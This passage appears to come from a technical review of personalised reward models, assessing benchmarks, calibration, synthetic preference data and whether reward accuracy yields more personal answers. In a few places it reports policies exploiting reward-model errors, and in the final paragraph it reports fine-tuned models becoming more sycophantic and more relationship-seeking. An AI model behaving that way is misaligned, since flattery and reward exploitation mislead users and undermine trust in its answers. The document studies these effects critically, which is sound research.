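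That rise is less impressive than it looks, because an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% with no examples. Reversed labels are a better test. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer, ICRM followed them with up to 89% accuracy. Hong and colleagues also tried reversing only some of the examples. If 30% are reversed, a perfectly calibrated model follows the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. On moral dilemmas written by people, ICRM's rate differed from the reversed share by an average of 9.9 percentage points with 8 examples and 7.6 points with 64. A prompted judge did worse at every number of examples they tried.

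The loss function mattered a great deal. For each pair, ICRM estimates both the probability μ that the user prefers the chosen answer and how sure it is of that probability. Its loss includes a penalty for moving away from complete uncertainty, and the penalty shrinks as the number of examples N grows. The loss on a pair is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, this is 92% for one example and 99.7% for 32. The usual preference loss always pushes the probability towards 100%, however little the model knows about the user. In a test on a safety dataset with 32 examples, a model trained with the usual loss missed the calibration target by 26 points. A model that guessed at random would miss it by 27. A fixed penalty reduced the error to 14 points, and one that shrinks with N reduced it to 10. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues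 that models trained with past choices in their input rarely react when the labels are reversed. Two developers could start from the same base model and get very different steerability.

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) reports an even larger effect of training, though for writing style rather than values. Its reward model reads one text by an author and scores two others by how closely they match that author's style. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 72% of pairs from kinds of writing absent from its training data, such as blogs and chat logs. After training on about 17,200 pairs, some with answers written by a language model, it was right on 92%, close to the 94% of a prompted Llama ten times its size. None of the test authors were in the training data, but there were only three of them. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen reached 90% after training, but the paper gives no score for it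 before training, so only one model has both scores, which is too few to show whether more steerable models gain more.

Prompting and training can even have opposite effects. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues personalised Llama by putting the participant's demographics in the prompt, in some cases with a written summary of their preferences. Participants rated this version 3.6 points below the unpersonalised model on the 100-point scale, but they rated a version with a learned vector for each participant 5.8 points above it. A developer who had tried only the prompt would have concluded that the model was not worth personalising. Much of the drop came from a side effect of prompting, which shortened the model's opening replies from an average of 306 characters to 262. Once the analysis controlled for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose the prompted model.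 PRISM-X tested policies rather than reward models, but prompting a judge could also have side effects.

### FSPO: a million synthetic choices

Synthetic pairs are the only practical source of large, balanced training sets, so it matters whether reward models trained on them work for real people. The argument for optimism comes from robotics, where engineers train robots in thousands of simulated worlds with random friction and lighting. None of these worlds has to match the real one exactly, because the robot learns to adapt. Similarly, simulated users may not need to resemble anyone in particular if they teach a reward model to infer a person's preferences from a few choices.

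Singh and colleagues built Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO) on this idea and generated more than a million synthetic preferences for it. The portion used for their later test with real people covers general questions from 1,500 personas of different ages, regions and genders. One problem was that language models tend to give the same answer every time, so the researchers had a model first list different viewpoints on each question and then write an answer from each. With several models writing answers this way, the average similarity between answers to a question fell from 0.94 to 0.71, where 1 means identical in meaning.

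The other problem was that a persona often did not determine which answer the person would prefer. A persona that never mentions food gives no reason to choose between a vegan recipe and a steakhouse. In such cases GPT-4o chose at random and added a line to the persona so that later judgements would agree. Before this step, repeated labels for the same persona and pair had an entropy of 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. Afterwards it was 0.13, about what a 97-to-3 split gives. The labels therefore depend on the profile, as the training recipe requires, but the added lines also make these users far more consistent than real people.

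FSPO fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter Llama with up to eight of a user's choices in its input. The same network writes answers and scores them, and its score for answer y is

r(x, y | choices) = β log [π(y | x, choices) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability before preference training, and β is a constant. An answer scores well if training and the user's choices have made it more likely.

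In a study with 50 real people, each participant chose between answers to nine questions, then compared FSPO's answers to 11 new questions with another model's. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the untuned model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the same range of viewpoints 72% of the time. Singh and colleagues kept length, formatting and the number of viewpoints similar, so length alone does not explain the preference.

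This shows transfer from synthetic to human preferences, but it may not show transfer of personalisation. On simulated users, FSPO beat the untuned model 82.6% of the time, and a shared model, trained on the same kind of preferences but without any information about the user, beat it 72.4% of the time. So about two thirds of FSPO's advantage over an even split required no knowledge of the user. Participants never compared FSPO with the shared model, or with FSPO given someone else's choices, so the 68% could come largely from generally better answers. Singh and colleagues also call diversity and consistency crucial for transfer, but no participant judged a model trained on data that lacked them.

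The study also provides no evidence about values. Singh and colleagues deliberately left out political and moral questions, partly because of the risk of reinforcing people's biases, and asked about topics like travel and podcasts. On PRISM, FSPO predicted the choices of held-out users with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for a shared model, but it was trained on PRISM for that test, so the result isn't evidence of transfer from synthetic data. The 21-point lead is also much larger than those in other results on this dataset. The paper does not explain how the past choices in the input were picked. If some came from the same turn as the test pair, they could have revealed the answer, even for a new user.

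### How well simulators match individuals

The robotics argument is weaker when the simulated users are meant to represent particular people, as when a judge uses a real person's profile to label pairs. Kirk and colleagues measured the quality of such labels by having GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, using that person's demographics, description of their values and written wishes for how an AI should behave.

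| Who ranked the four models | Favourite matches the participant's | Kendall correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that GPT-4o agreed with the participant on about 61% of pairs of models. Its ranking for the whole group, however, was almost perfect, with a correlation of 0.98 or higher. Its one mistake, an important one, was to rank the model trained on pooled preferences above the personalised one when given the real conversations. People had ranked the personalised model slightly higher.

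A reward model trained on labels like these would learn a lot about what people like in general and little about how individuals differ. More data would help if the simulator's errors were random, because training averages them out, but if the errors come from stereotypes, such as assuming that older people want formal answers, the model would learn those stereotypes more thoroughly.

### Personalized RewardBench: chosen and rejected by rubric

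*Personalized RewardBench*, published in April 2026, shows what can happen when a personalised reward model trained on one dataset is tested on another. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, the collection of forum posts that Zhang and colleagues used to test P-GenRM. Each question has a rubric of about five points that the asker wanted covered, drawn from their own account of what they needed. Gemini-3-Flash was given the rubric when it wrote the chosen answer, and was told to avoid those points when it wrote the rejected one. The benchmark has 2,830 answer pairs, one per user, on arts, lifestyle and society.

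Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrote the ones they found unsatisfactory. After the rewrites, the chosen answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 for meeting the asker's needs, and the rejected ones about 1.5. The benchmark's paper describes the two sets as equal in general quality, but annotators rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness, depending on the subject, and lower for accuracy and relevance too.

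The table gives accuracy in per cent. Only the top row used any information about the asker's needs. The last five models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on Chatbot Arena pairs. Their scores here are without a summary of the user.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the rubric (oracle) | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
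| InternLM2-7B reward model | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Skywork-V2-8B reward model | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| GPO | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| Shared model | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |

The personalised models scored between 49% and 68%, often below general reward models that had no training for personalisation. Failure to transfer is one possible explanation, but the training data and changes to the methods could also have lowered the scores. The filtered Arena set that Ryan and colleagues released has only 1,338 pairs, with a median of seven per user, whereas the general models were trained on far larger collections. The benchmark has one question per user, so its developers had to rebuild methods that need a history. PAL, for example, normally fits a set of weights to each user's choices, but for the benchmark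 a small network predicted them from text. The shared model also did badly, although the same training brought it to between 69% and 71% with a 3-billion-parameter base. Since a smaller base gains 10 points, the low scores probably have more to do with the training set-up than with personalisation.

### Above chance without a profile

Gemini-3-Flash got the best score, 75.9%, without any information about the user, so the score isn't evidence of skill at personalisation. The other general models in the table were also tested without user information. If the pairs differed only in personal preference, all of these models should have scored about 50%.

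The developers explain this by saying that personal needs partly overlap with what everyone wants. For example, one asker's rubric includes communication with a supervisor, which any sensible answer to a problem at work would mention. The lower helpfulness of the rejected answers also supports this explanation, since a model can often find the right answer just by choosing the more helpful one. Gemini-3-Flash may have had a further advantage because it wrote all the answers.

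Reward models could also identify the right answer from its style. The developers tested this with simple classifiers that saw only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of", or features such as sentence length. These were right on 61% to 65% of the pairs, and the developers take this as evidence that style is not a reliable cue. But 65% is well above chance and higher than most of the Arena-trained models scored, although the classifiers, unlike the reward models, had trained on the benchmark's own pairs. Paraphrasing all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about 2 points, which is better evidence for the developers' view because it shows that at least those models were mostly responding to content.

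The general models became less accurate when given a raw profile of ten of the user's past questions. The developers attribute this to training inputs that contained only a prompt and an answer. They trained a separate model to guess the rubric from these questions. With this guess in the input, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's selection step helped in much the same way.

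Among the models trained on Arena pairs, a short written summary of the user raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for those built on the 8-billion-parameter base, but in only 5 of 15 for those built on the smaller one. The smaller base started with higher scores, so the summary may have helped mainly where the model was weak. This is some evidence that the strongest base model doesn't gain the most from a profile, though many of the differences are within the margin of error.

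Other attempts to transfer between datasets have also worked poorly. The shared preferences that Eldagla and colleagues learned from PRISM made predictions worse on Community Alignment. Transfer to a new topic seems easier. The PRISM-X participants had not discussed emotional wellbeing as a set topic in the original study, but they preferred the fine-tuned models about as much on that topic as on the others. However, they were the same people using a similar interface, and the pooled preference accounted for most of the transfer.

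### Learning the style and missing the value

Suppose a user always picks answers that are both devout and formal. A reward model that learns to prefer formality will predict the user's choices correctly as long as the two go together, but fail when a devout answer is casual. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models resolve this ambiguity.

Their method ties a value to a surface feature in a user's past choices, then separates the two in a test. The values are six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including fairness and avoiding harm, and five of Schwartz's values. The 20 surface features include formal or informal address. In one case, a user choosing software to review contracts keeps picking a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its methods. After 5, 20 or 40 such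 choices, the test pairs a tool that avoids harm but never changes with one that corrects errors and adapts. A model that has inferred the value predicts that the user will pick the harm-avoiding tool.

Nine models, making about 105,000 predictions in total, followed the value only 30% of the time. Every model was below 50%, and larger ones were slightly worse on average. Giving the models forty examples helped no more than giving them five. Telling them to go by the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Tradition was the exception among the values, at 51%.

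The 30% cannot simply be read as an error rate, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and the user might really have cared about adaptability. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always reasonable. They did not have people make the same inference, though people who were told which value the user held predicted the matching option 91% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the result is close to what Ghate and colleagues found with explicit profiles, where models chose style over values in about two thirds of conflicts. The language models also did well when they were given the values the options expressed, so the difficulty lies in working out the value from the choices.

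All of this happened in the prompt, and Ashkinaze and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning would help. There is good reason to think that ordinary preference training would produce the same error. Let v be +1 if answer A fits the user's values better than B and −1 if it fits them worse, and let s be the same for style. Suppose the model's embedding registers style k times as strongly as values, so the gap between the two scores is

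d = a·v + b·k·s

where a and b are the weights that training has to find. If v and s are equal in every training pair, the loss depends only on the sum a + bk, and nothing in the data favours the value over the style. Gradient descent then favours whichever feature the embedding registers more strongly. Starting from zero, b grows k times as fast as a, so style ends up contributing k² times as much to the gap.

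With k = 2 and a gap of 5 on the training pairs, values contribute 1 and style contributes 4. The model's loss is then nearly zero, and it is right on every held-out pair in which values and style favour the same answer. But when one answer fits only the user's values and the other fits only their style, the gap is 1 − 4 = −3, and the model gives the first answer a 5% chance of being chosen.

Real correlations are weaker than this. If style and values agree in 90% of pairs and the labels always follow values, the other 10% can correct the model, but in a set the size of the filtered Arena data that is only about 130 pairs, spread over every value and topic. Style and values can easily be correlated in synthetic data too. A language model writing for a traditional persona may write formally, and a reward model trained on the results can learn to match traditional profiles with formal answers.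 That reward model would pass any test built with the same generator but choose the wrong answers for a traditional user who likes plain talk. EVALUESTEER removes this correlation by varying values and style separately. That is the best argument for training on pairs like these, although it does not guarantee that the model will learn anything useful about real people.

### An experiment that would answer the question

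The experiment would start with about a dozen base models, ranked by how well they follow value profiles in a prompt. EVALUESTEER's six models would be too few, because a rank correlation across six must reach 0.89 to differ significantly from zero, compared with 0.59 across twelve. The set should include pretrained models alongside their instruction-tuned versions, to show whether the ranking reflects a general ability to follow instructions.

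Researchers would then give every model the same training on profile-conditioned pairs. Each pair would appear under opposite profiles, and the data would balance values and style. EVALUESTEER could not supply the training data because its pairs reuse answers to only 24 questions, and a model could memorise those answers. As a control, researchers would train a second copy of each model on the same pairs with the profiles shuffled. Any gains in this copy would come from practice with the format and from general preferences, not from the profiles.

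Three tests would follow. The first would use values that never appeared in training. With Schwartz's 19 values, researchers could repeat the training five times, leaving out three or four values each time so that each is left out once. The second would use the profiles of unseen users, including combinations of values absent from the training set. The third would use pairs labelled by people who had completed a values questionnaire, and would compare each model's accuracy when given the labeller's own profile and when given the average one. A planted preference, like those Eldagla and colleagues used, would show whether the test could detect a real effect.

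The main result should be the correlation between a model's prompted score and its score after training, rather than its gain from training. Suppose one model rises from 75% to 90% and another from 60% to 85%. The first model is more steerable and gains less, but it is still the better choice. Noise also distorts the gain, since a model whose score before training is 3 points too high by chance will seem to improve by 3 points too few.

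If the ranking held on unseen values and on human labels, developers could choose a base model with a quick prompting test. If it held only on synthetic pairs, a high score on EVALUESTEER would predict high scores on similar benchmarks and little else. If the shuffled copies did as well as the others on human labels, the choice of base model would hardly matter for personalisation, because training would have taught none of the models anything about individuals that helps predict their choices.

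## Whether a more accurate reward model gives more personal answers

A reward model only scores answers, so users don't benefit until the scores change the answers they receive. Developers can train the policy on the scores, use them to choose among several finished answers, or use them to steer the policy word by word. These methods depend on the scores in different ways, so pairwise accuracy is only a rough guide to whether each will succeed.

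### From scores to answers

A reward model that gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's own answers provides little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that this low variance slows reinforcement learning even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, and that a reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another.

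A model trained on the scores also learns to exploit their errors. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), the paper that introduced MRM, warns that this problem may be worse for personalised reward models, because they learn from little feedback, which may also be narrow.

Training a separate policy for every user would be very expensive, and Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) rule it out for any realistic number of users in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. But a developer can train one policy for everyone and give it a vector for each user, as Kirk and colleagues did in PRISM-X. They trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Each vector took up the space of ten tokens, while personalising by prompt used 38 times as many.

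In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, mainly near the top. If scores and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, the selected answer beats the policy's average answer by

gain = ρ × σ × m

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the policy's answers and m is how far the best of N random draws lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. For N = 16, m is 1.77. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derive a similar formula in which the gain grows with √(ln N).

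Under the same assumptions, pairwise accuracy on the policy's own answers is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. An accuracy of 63% corresponds to ρ = 0.40 and a gain of 0.70σ, and 65% to ρ = 0.45 and a gain of 0.80σ. P-GenRM's 2-point lead over a shared model on PRISM would therefore improve quality by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The improvement could be smaller, because test pairs often come from different language models and are easier to tell apart than 16 answers from the same model.

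Best-of-N adds time to every request. In Zhang and He's measurements, a 4-billion-parameter policy took 1.5 seconds to write an answer, while a small reward model took 2.3 milliseconds to score one. Large reward models are much slower. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) timed four with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These took 2.4 seconds on average to score 64 short answers the policy had written in 0.65 seconds. Rezk and colleagues consider best-of-N too slow for personalised text.

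They therefore tested reward-guided decoding, in which the policy writes a single answer and the reward model scores several candidates for each next token (a word or part of a word). The method, called ARGS, picks the token with the highest

policy's score for the token + w × r(prompt, answer so far + token)

where w sets the influence of the reward. This needs no training of the policy, but it needs many calls to the reward model. With ten candidates per step, an answer of 200 tokens takes 2,000 evaluations. The reward model also has to score unfinished answers, although it usually learned from complete ones. After "I'm sorry for your", nobody can tell whether a religious or a secular reply will follow.

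### Policy accuracy on TLDR and PRISM

Rezk and colleagues studied whether accurate reward models are also good at guiding a policy. They tested LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and a simple method that trains a small network for each user. They also tested shared reward models, including GenARM, which is designed to score individual tokens. All the reward models were small, with at most 0.5 billion parameters.

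The preferences came from three datasets. TLDR, which consists of Reddit summaries, had 10 users for training the shared parts and 31 new users with 100 choices each. PRISM had 1,232 training users and 139 new users with only about 15 choices each. Pref-LaMP, the team's own dataset, had 485 training users and 126 new users with about 49 choices each.

Their measure, policy accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs on which guided decoding's scoring rule scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The rule combines the reward with the policy's average log-probability per token. Leaving out the reward shows how well the policy alone separates chosen from rejected answers. The table gives results on TLDR, in per cent, for policies of three sizes.

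| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 360M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAL | 87.0 | – | – | – |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Network per user, averaged version | 77.8 | 52.9 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Network per user | 76.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Shared model | 73.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
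| PReF | 65.3 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| GenARM | 53.7 | 53.1 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Shared model, averaged over tokens | 38.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Policy without a reward | – | 62.0 | 61.6 | 64.6 |

PAL was the most accurate reward model but does not support guided decoding. LoRe was the only method that improved on the unaided policy at any policy size, with gains of 16 to 20 points. The Kendall correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for the others. With eight methods, a Kendall correlation has to reach about 0.64 to differ significantly from zero, so these results cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

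On PRISM, the shared reward model was 77.9% accurate, while the personalised models ranged from 52.8% to PReF's 74.3%. Reward-model accuracy was again only weakly correlated with policy accuracy, at 0.17 to 0.29. Rezk and colleagues cite VPL, which was 9.5 points less accurate than the shared model as a reward model but had the highest policy accuracy, though only with the two smaller policies. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, VPL scored 63.8% and the shared model 64.5%.

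These differences are well within the noise. The PRISM percentages are all multiples of 1/417, which suggests three runs on 139 pairs, one pair per new user. That would give a margin of error of about 8 points. Rezk and colleagues used a subset because measuring policy accuracy takes a lot of computation, and they report that the shared model also came first on the full test set.

### Comparing output with titles that people wrote

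Policy accuracy still measures how a system ranks existing answers. Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to test what the system writes, using researchers' abstracts and the titles they chose for them. The policy writes a title for a new abstract, and ROUGE-1 scores the word overlap between that title and the real one from 0 to 100. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
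| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 85.0 | 69.1 | 46.0 |
| Shared model, averaged over tokens | 84.7 | 78.4 | 38.9 |
| GenARM | 83.9 | 72.1 | 45.2 |
| Network per user, averaged version | 67.3 | 64.0 | 45.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 37.6 |
| No reward or examples | – | – | 45.5 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

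The shared model was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRe, but their titles were equally close to the real ones. Across all methods, ROUGE-1 had a slightly negative correlation with both reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy. The system with the highest policy accuracy produced some of the worst titles. Rezk and colleagues suggest that a single badly scored token can make the rest of the text worse, which a test on finished answers cannot detect.

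The results may reflect the limits of guided decoding more than the accuracy of the reward models. The ROUGE-1 scores for the shared model, LoRe and the averaged network are within 0.05 points of each other at each of the four policy sizes. Reward models this different would be unlikely to produce such similar scores if they had much influence on the wording. The policy probably determined nearly every word, in which case even a perfect reward model might have made little difference.

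A reward model can also be accurate on this dataset without using any information about the author. The rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper, by another author on a similar topic. Rezk and colleagues chose human titles because language-model titles were too easy to detect, but a title for the wrong paper is worse for any reader. A shared model can therefore reach 85% accuracy by matching titles to abstracts.

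Putting similar examples in the prompt worked best for the two larger policies. At 7 billion parameters, it beat the best reward method by about 3 points. Guidance was better for the two smaller policies, by about 1.5 points. Even random examples helped the largest policy, so part of the gain may come from seeing what academic titles look like. The experiment didn't test another researcher's titles as examples, which would have shown how much of the gain came from personalisation.

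### Win rates from a method's own reward model

Researchers often report the share of comparisons in which a reward model scores the answers it guided above the policy's default answers. By this measure, with the 7-billion-parameter policy, the shared model won 99.9% of comparisons, GenARM 99.8% and LoRe 73.7%. Yet GenARM's titles were slightly further from the real ones than the default titles were.

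A high win rate is almost guaranteed, because the same scores select the answers and judge them. Even if a reward model assigned scores at random, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would beat a seventeenth in 16 cases out of 17, a win rate of 94%. If a reward model wrongly favours titles with a colon, guidance will add colons and the same model will then give those titles higher scores. P-GenRM's developers avoided this particular problem by having other language models rate their policy's answers.

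### Six reward models in best-of-N and PPO

*Personalized RewardBench* reports a more favourable result. Six general reward models each picked the best of 16 whole answers by a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and each also trained a copy of that policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A 32-billion-parameter language model then judged the answers against each asker's rubric. The judge's verdicts on the benchmark's pairs agreed with human ratings 97.5% of the time. The table gives each reward model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three subject areas, and the judge's average score from 0 to 1. The untrained policy scored 0.136.

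| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation between accuracy on the new benchmark and the judge's score was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. For PersonalRewardBench, the earlier benchmark by Ryan and colleagues, the best-of-N correlation was 0.09 on both the Chatbot Arena and PRISM parts, and the PPO correlation was 0.03 on Chatbot Arena and 0.14 on PRISM. The new benchmark agreed more closely with the judge on every measure, including ones that give more weight to the top of the ranking.

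But six models are too few to establish any of this. All the correlations are far below the 0.89 needed for significance, and swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking could produce the whole difference between 0.26 and 0.09. The least accurate model, InternLM2-1.8B, came second in both tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The paper argues that the ranking is robust because each model's accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. Using that many pairs makes the accuracies precise, but the correlations still rest on only six models.

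The PPO results also depend on the training set-up. The developers left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, which makes it easier for the policy to exploit errors in the reward. Two of the six policies ended up worse than before training.

The experiment also does not test personalised reward models, since all six are shared across users. It shows at most that a reward model whose general preferences fit the rubrics can improve answers to those questions.

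### Whether the two results conflict

Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, so the results do not contradict each other statistically. The experiments also differ in almost every other way. Rezk and colleagues guided a policy of up to 7 billion parameters token by token and compared short titles with real ones. The Personalized RewardBench experiment used whole answers from a much weaker policy and judged them against a list of needs. A weak policy writes more bad answers, so a general reward model can help just by scoring them low.

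Ma and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Personalized RewardBench, ran experiments that separate some of these factors. They trained a small scoring network on a 7-billion-parameter policy's own answers, labelled by their word overlap with a reference text, then used it to select answers and to guide the policy's choice of tokens. On academic titles, selecting the best of 64 answers scored 0.396 on ROUGE-L, a related measure based on word order, while guidance scored 0.382. Making the guidance ten times stronger did not change the guidance score. Across nine datasets, guidance usually did no better than choosing from one to four answers. This supports the suspicion that the way the reward model was used limited Rezk's results.

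The result also depends on how success is measured. On the questions that Personalized RewardBench also uses, the best of four general reward models, including InternLM2-7B and Skywork-V2-8B, selected answers no closer to the reference than a single random answer. Gemini wrote the reference answers for the benchmark, so the test measures similarity to one particular text. An answer that met all of an asker's needs in different words could score poorly.

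Zhang and He provide the best evidence that a more accurate reward model can give more personal answers when developers measure its accuracy on the right set of answers. They trained a reward model for each of 30 authors on titles that the policy had written for the author's earlier abstracts, then used it to select the best of 30 titles for each new abstract. The table gives the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L with their strongest prompt.

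| Selection | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 0.584 |
| Shared reward model | 0.563 |
| Ordinary reward model per author | 0.600 |
| Reward model per author that also estimates its uncertainty | 0.647 |
| Best available title | 0.689 |

The last kind of reward model gives less weight in training to examples it cannot predict. Over five writing tasks and two kinds of prompt, it achieved 51–84% of the possible gain. Its scores also correlated much more strongly with the true ones within each set of candidates, and Zhang and He's formula predicted the final results from such correlations with an average error of about 3%. So a more accurate reward model led to better text here, but the authors had about 400 abstracts each, far more than most users could supply.

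Whether the text became more personal is less certain. Zhang and He's new training loss may account for much of the gain, but they did not test a shared model with it. Ma and colleagues tested personalisation more directly, using explanations of why a product suits a user. They gave each personalised method, including VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe, another user's parameters or past choices. For every trained method, this changed the ROUGE-L of the selected text by at most 0.0008. They attribute this to the policy already having the user's profile in its prompt, so that all the candidates were personalised before selection began. A reward model might matter more if the policy wrote its candidates without a profile.

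### What titles can show about values

Academic titles show an author's habits of phrasing and the conventions of a field, but very little about the author's views on religion, family or authority. Authors also write their own titles, whereas a chatbot user may want an answer they could not have written.

Word overlap is a particularly poor measure of values. "You should stay with the church" and "You should not stay with the church" give opposite advice, but their ROUGE-1 score is 92 out of 100. Two replies that give the same advice could share hardly any words. Pref-LaMP is a useful warning against judging personalisation by reward-model accuracy alone, but it therefore cannot show whether a reward model that matches value profiles leads to answers that fit them.

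### A decisive study with real users

The closest existing test is in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. In a study of the paper's method, PReF, 25 participants preferred the answers it selected for them to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. The study did not compare PReF's selections with those of a shared reward model choosing from the same pool, so participants may have preferred them because they were better in general rather than more personal.

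A decisive study would recruit people who had completed a values questionnaire and ask them to submit questions whose answers depend on a person's values. One policy would write 16 answers to each question without a profile in its prompt. A shared reward model and a personalised one, trained on the same data, would each choose an answer. The personalised model would choose once with the participant's own profile and once with another participant's. Participants would then compare the selected answers, along with one the policy had written with their profile in its prompt, without knowing how each was produced. Answers should be similar in length, as in the study by Singh and colleagues.

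For some questions, participants should rank all 16 answers. Their rankings could be used to measure each reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers and to show how much perfect selection could achieve. Repeating the selection with a dozen or more reward models of different accuracy would test whether the more accurate ones choose answers that people like better. Other groups of participants could receive answers from guided decoding and from trained policies, to show whether the result depends on how the reward model is used.

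If people preferred the personalised model's choice 53% of the time, researchers would need about 2,200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. This would take around 320 people with ten comparisons each, if results from the same person had a correlation of 0.05. Only comparisons where the two models chose different answers would count.

Participants should also judge the answers again some weeks later, and say separately which answer they liked and which fitted their values. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning on PRISM preferences made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and that people rated answers with these traits more highly in the short term. A reward model could predict such ratings accurately and still lead to answers that conflict with the values a person stated in the questionnaire.
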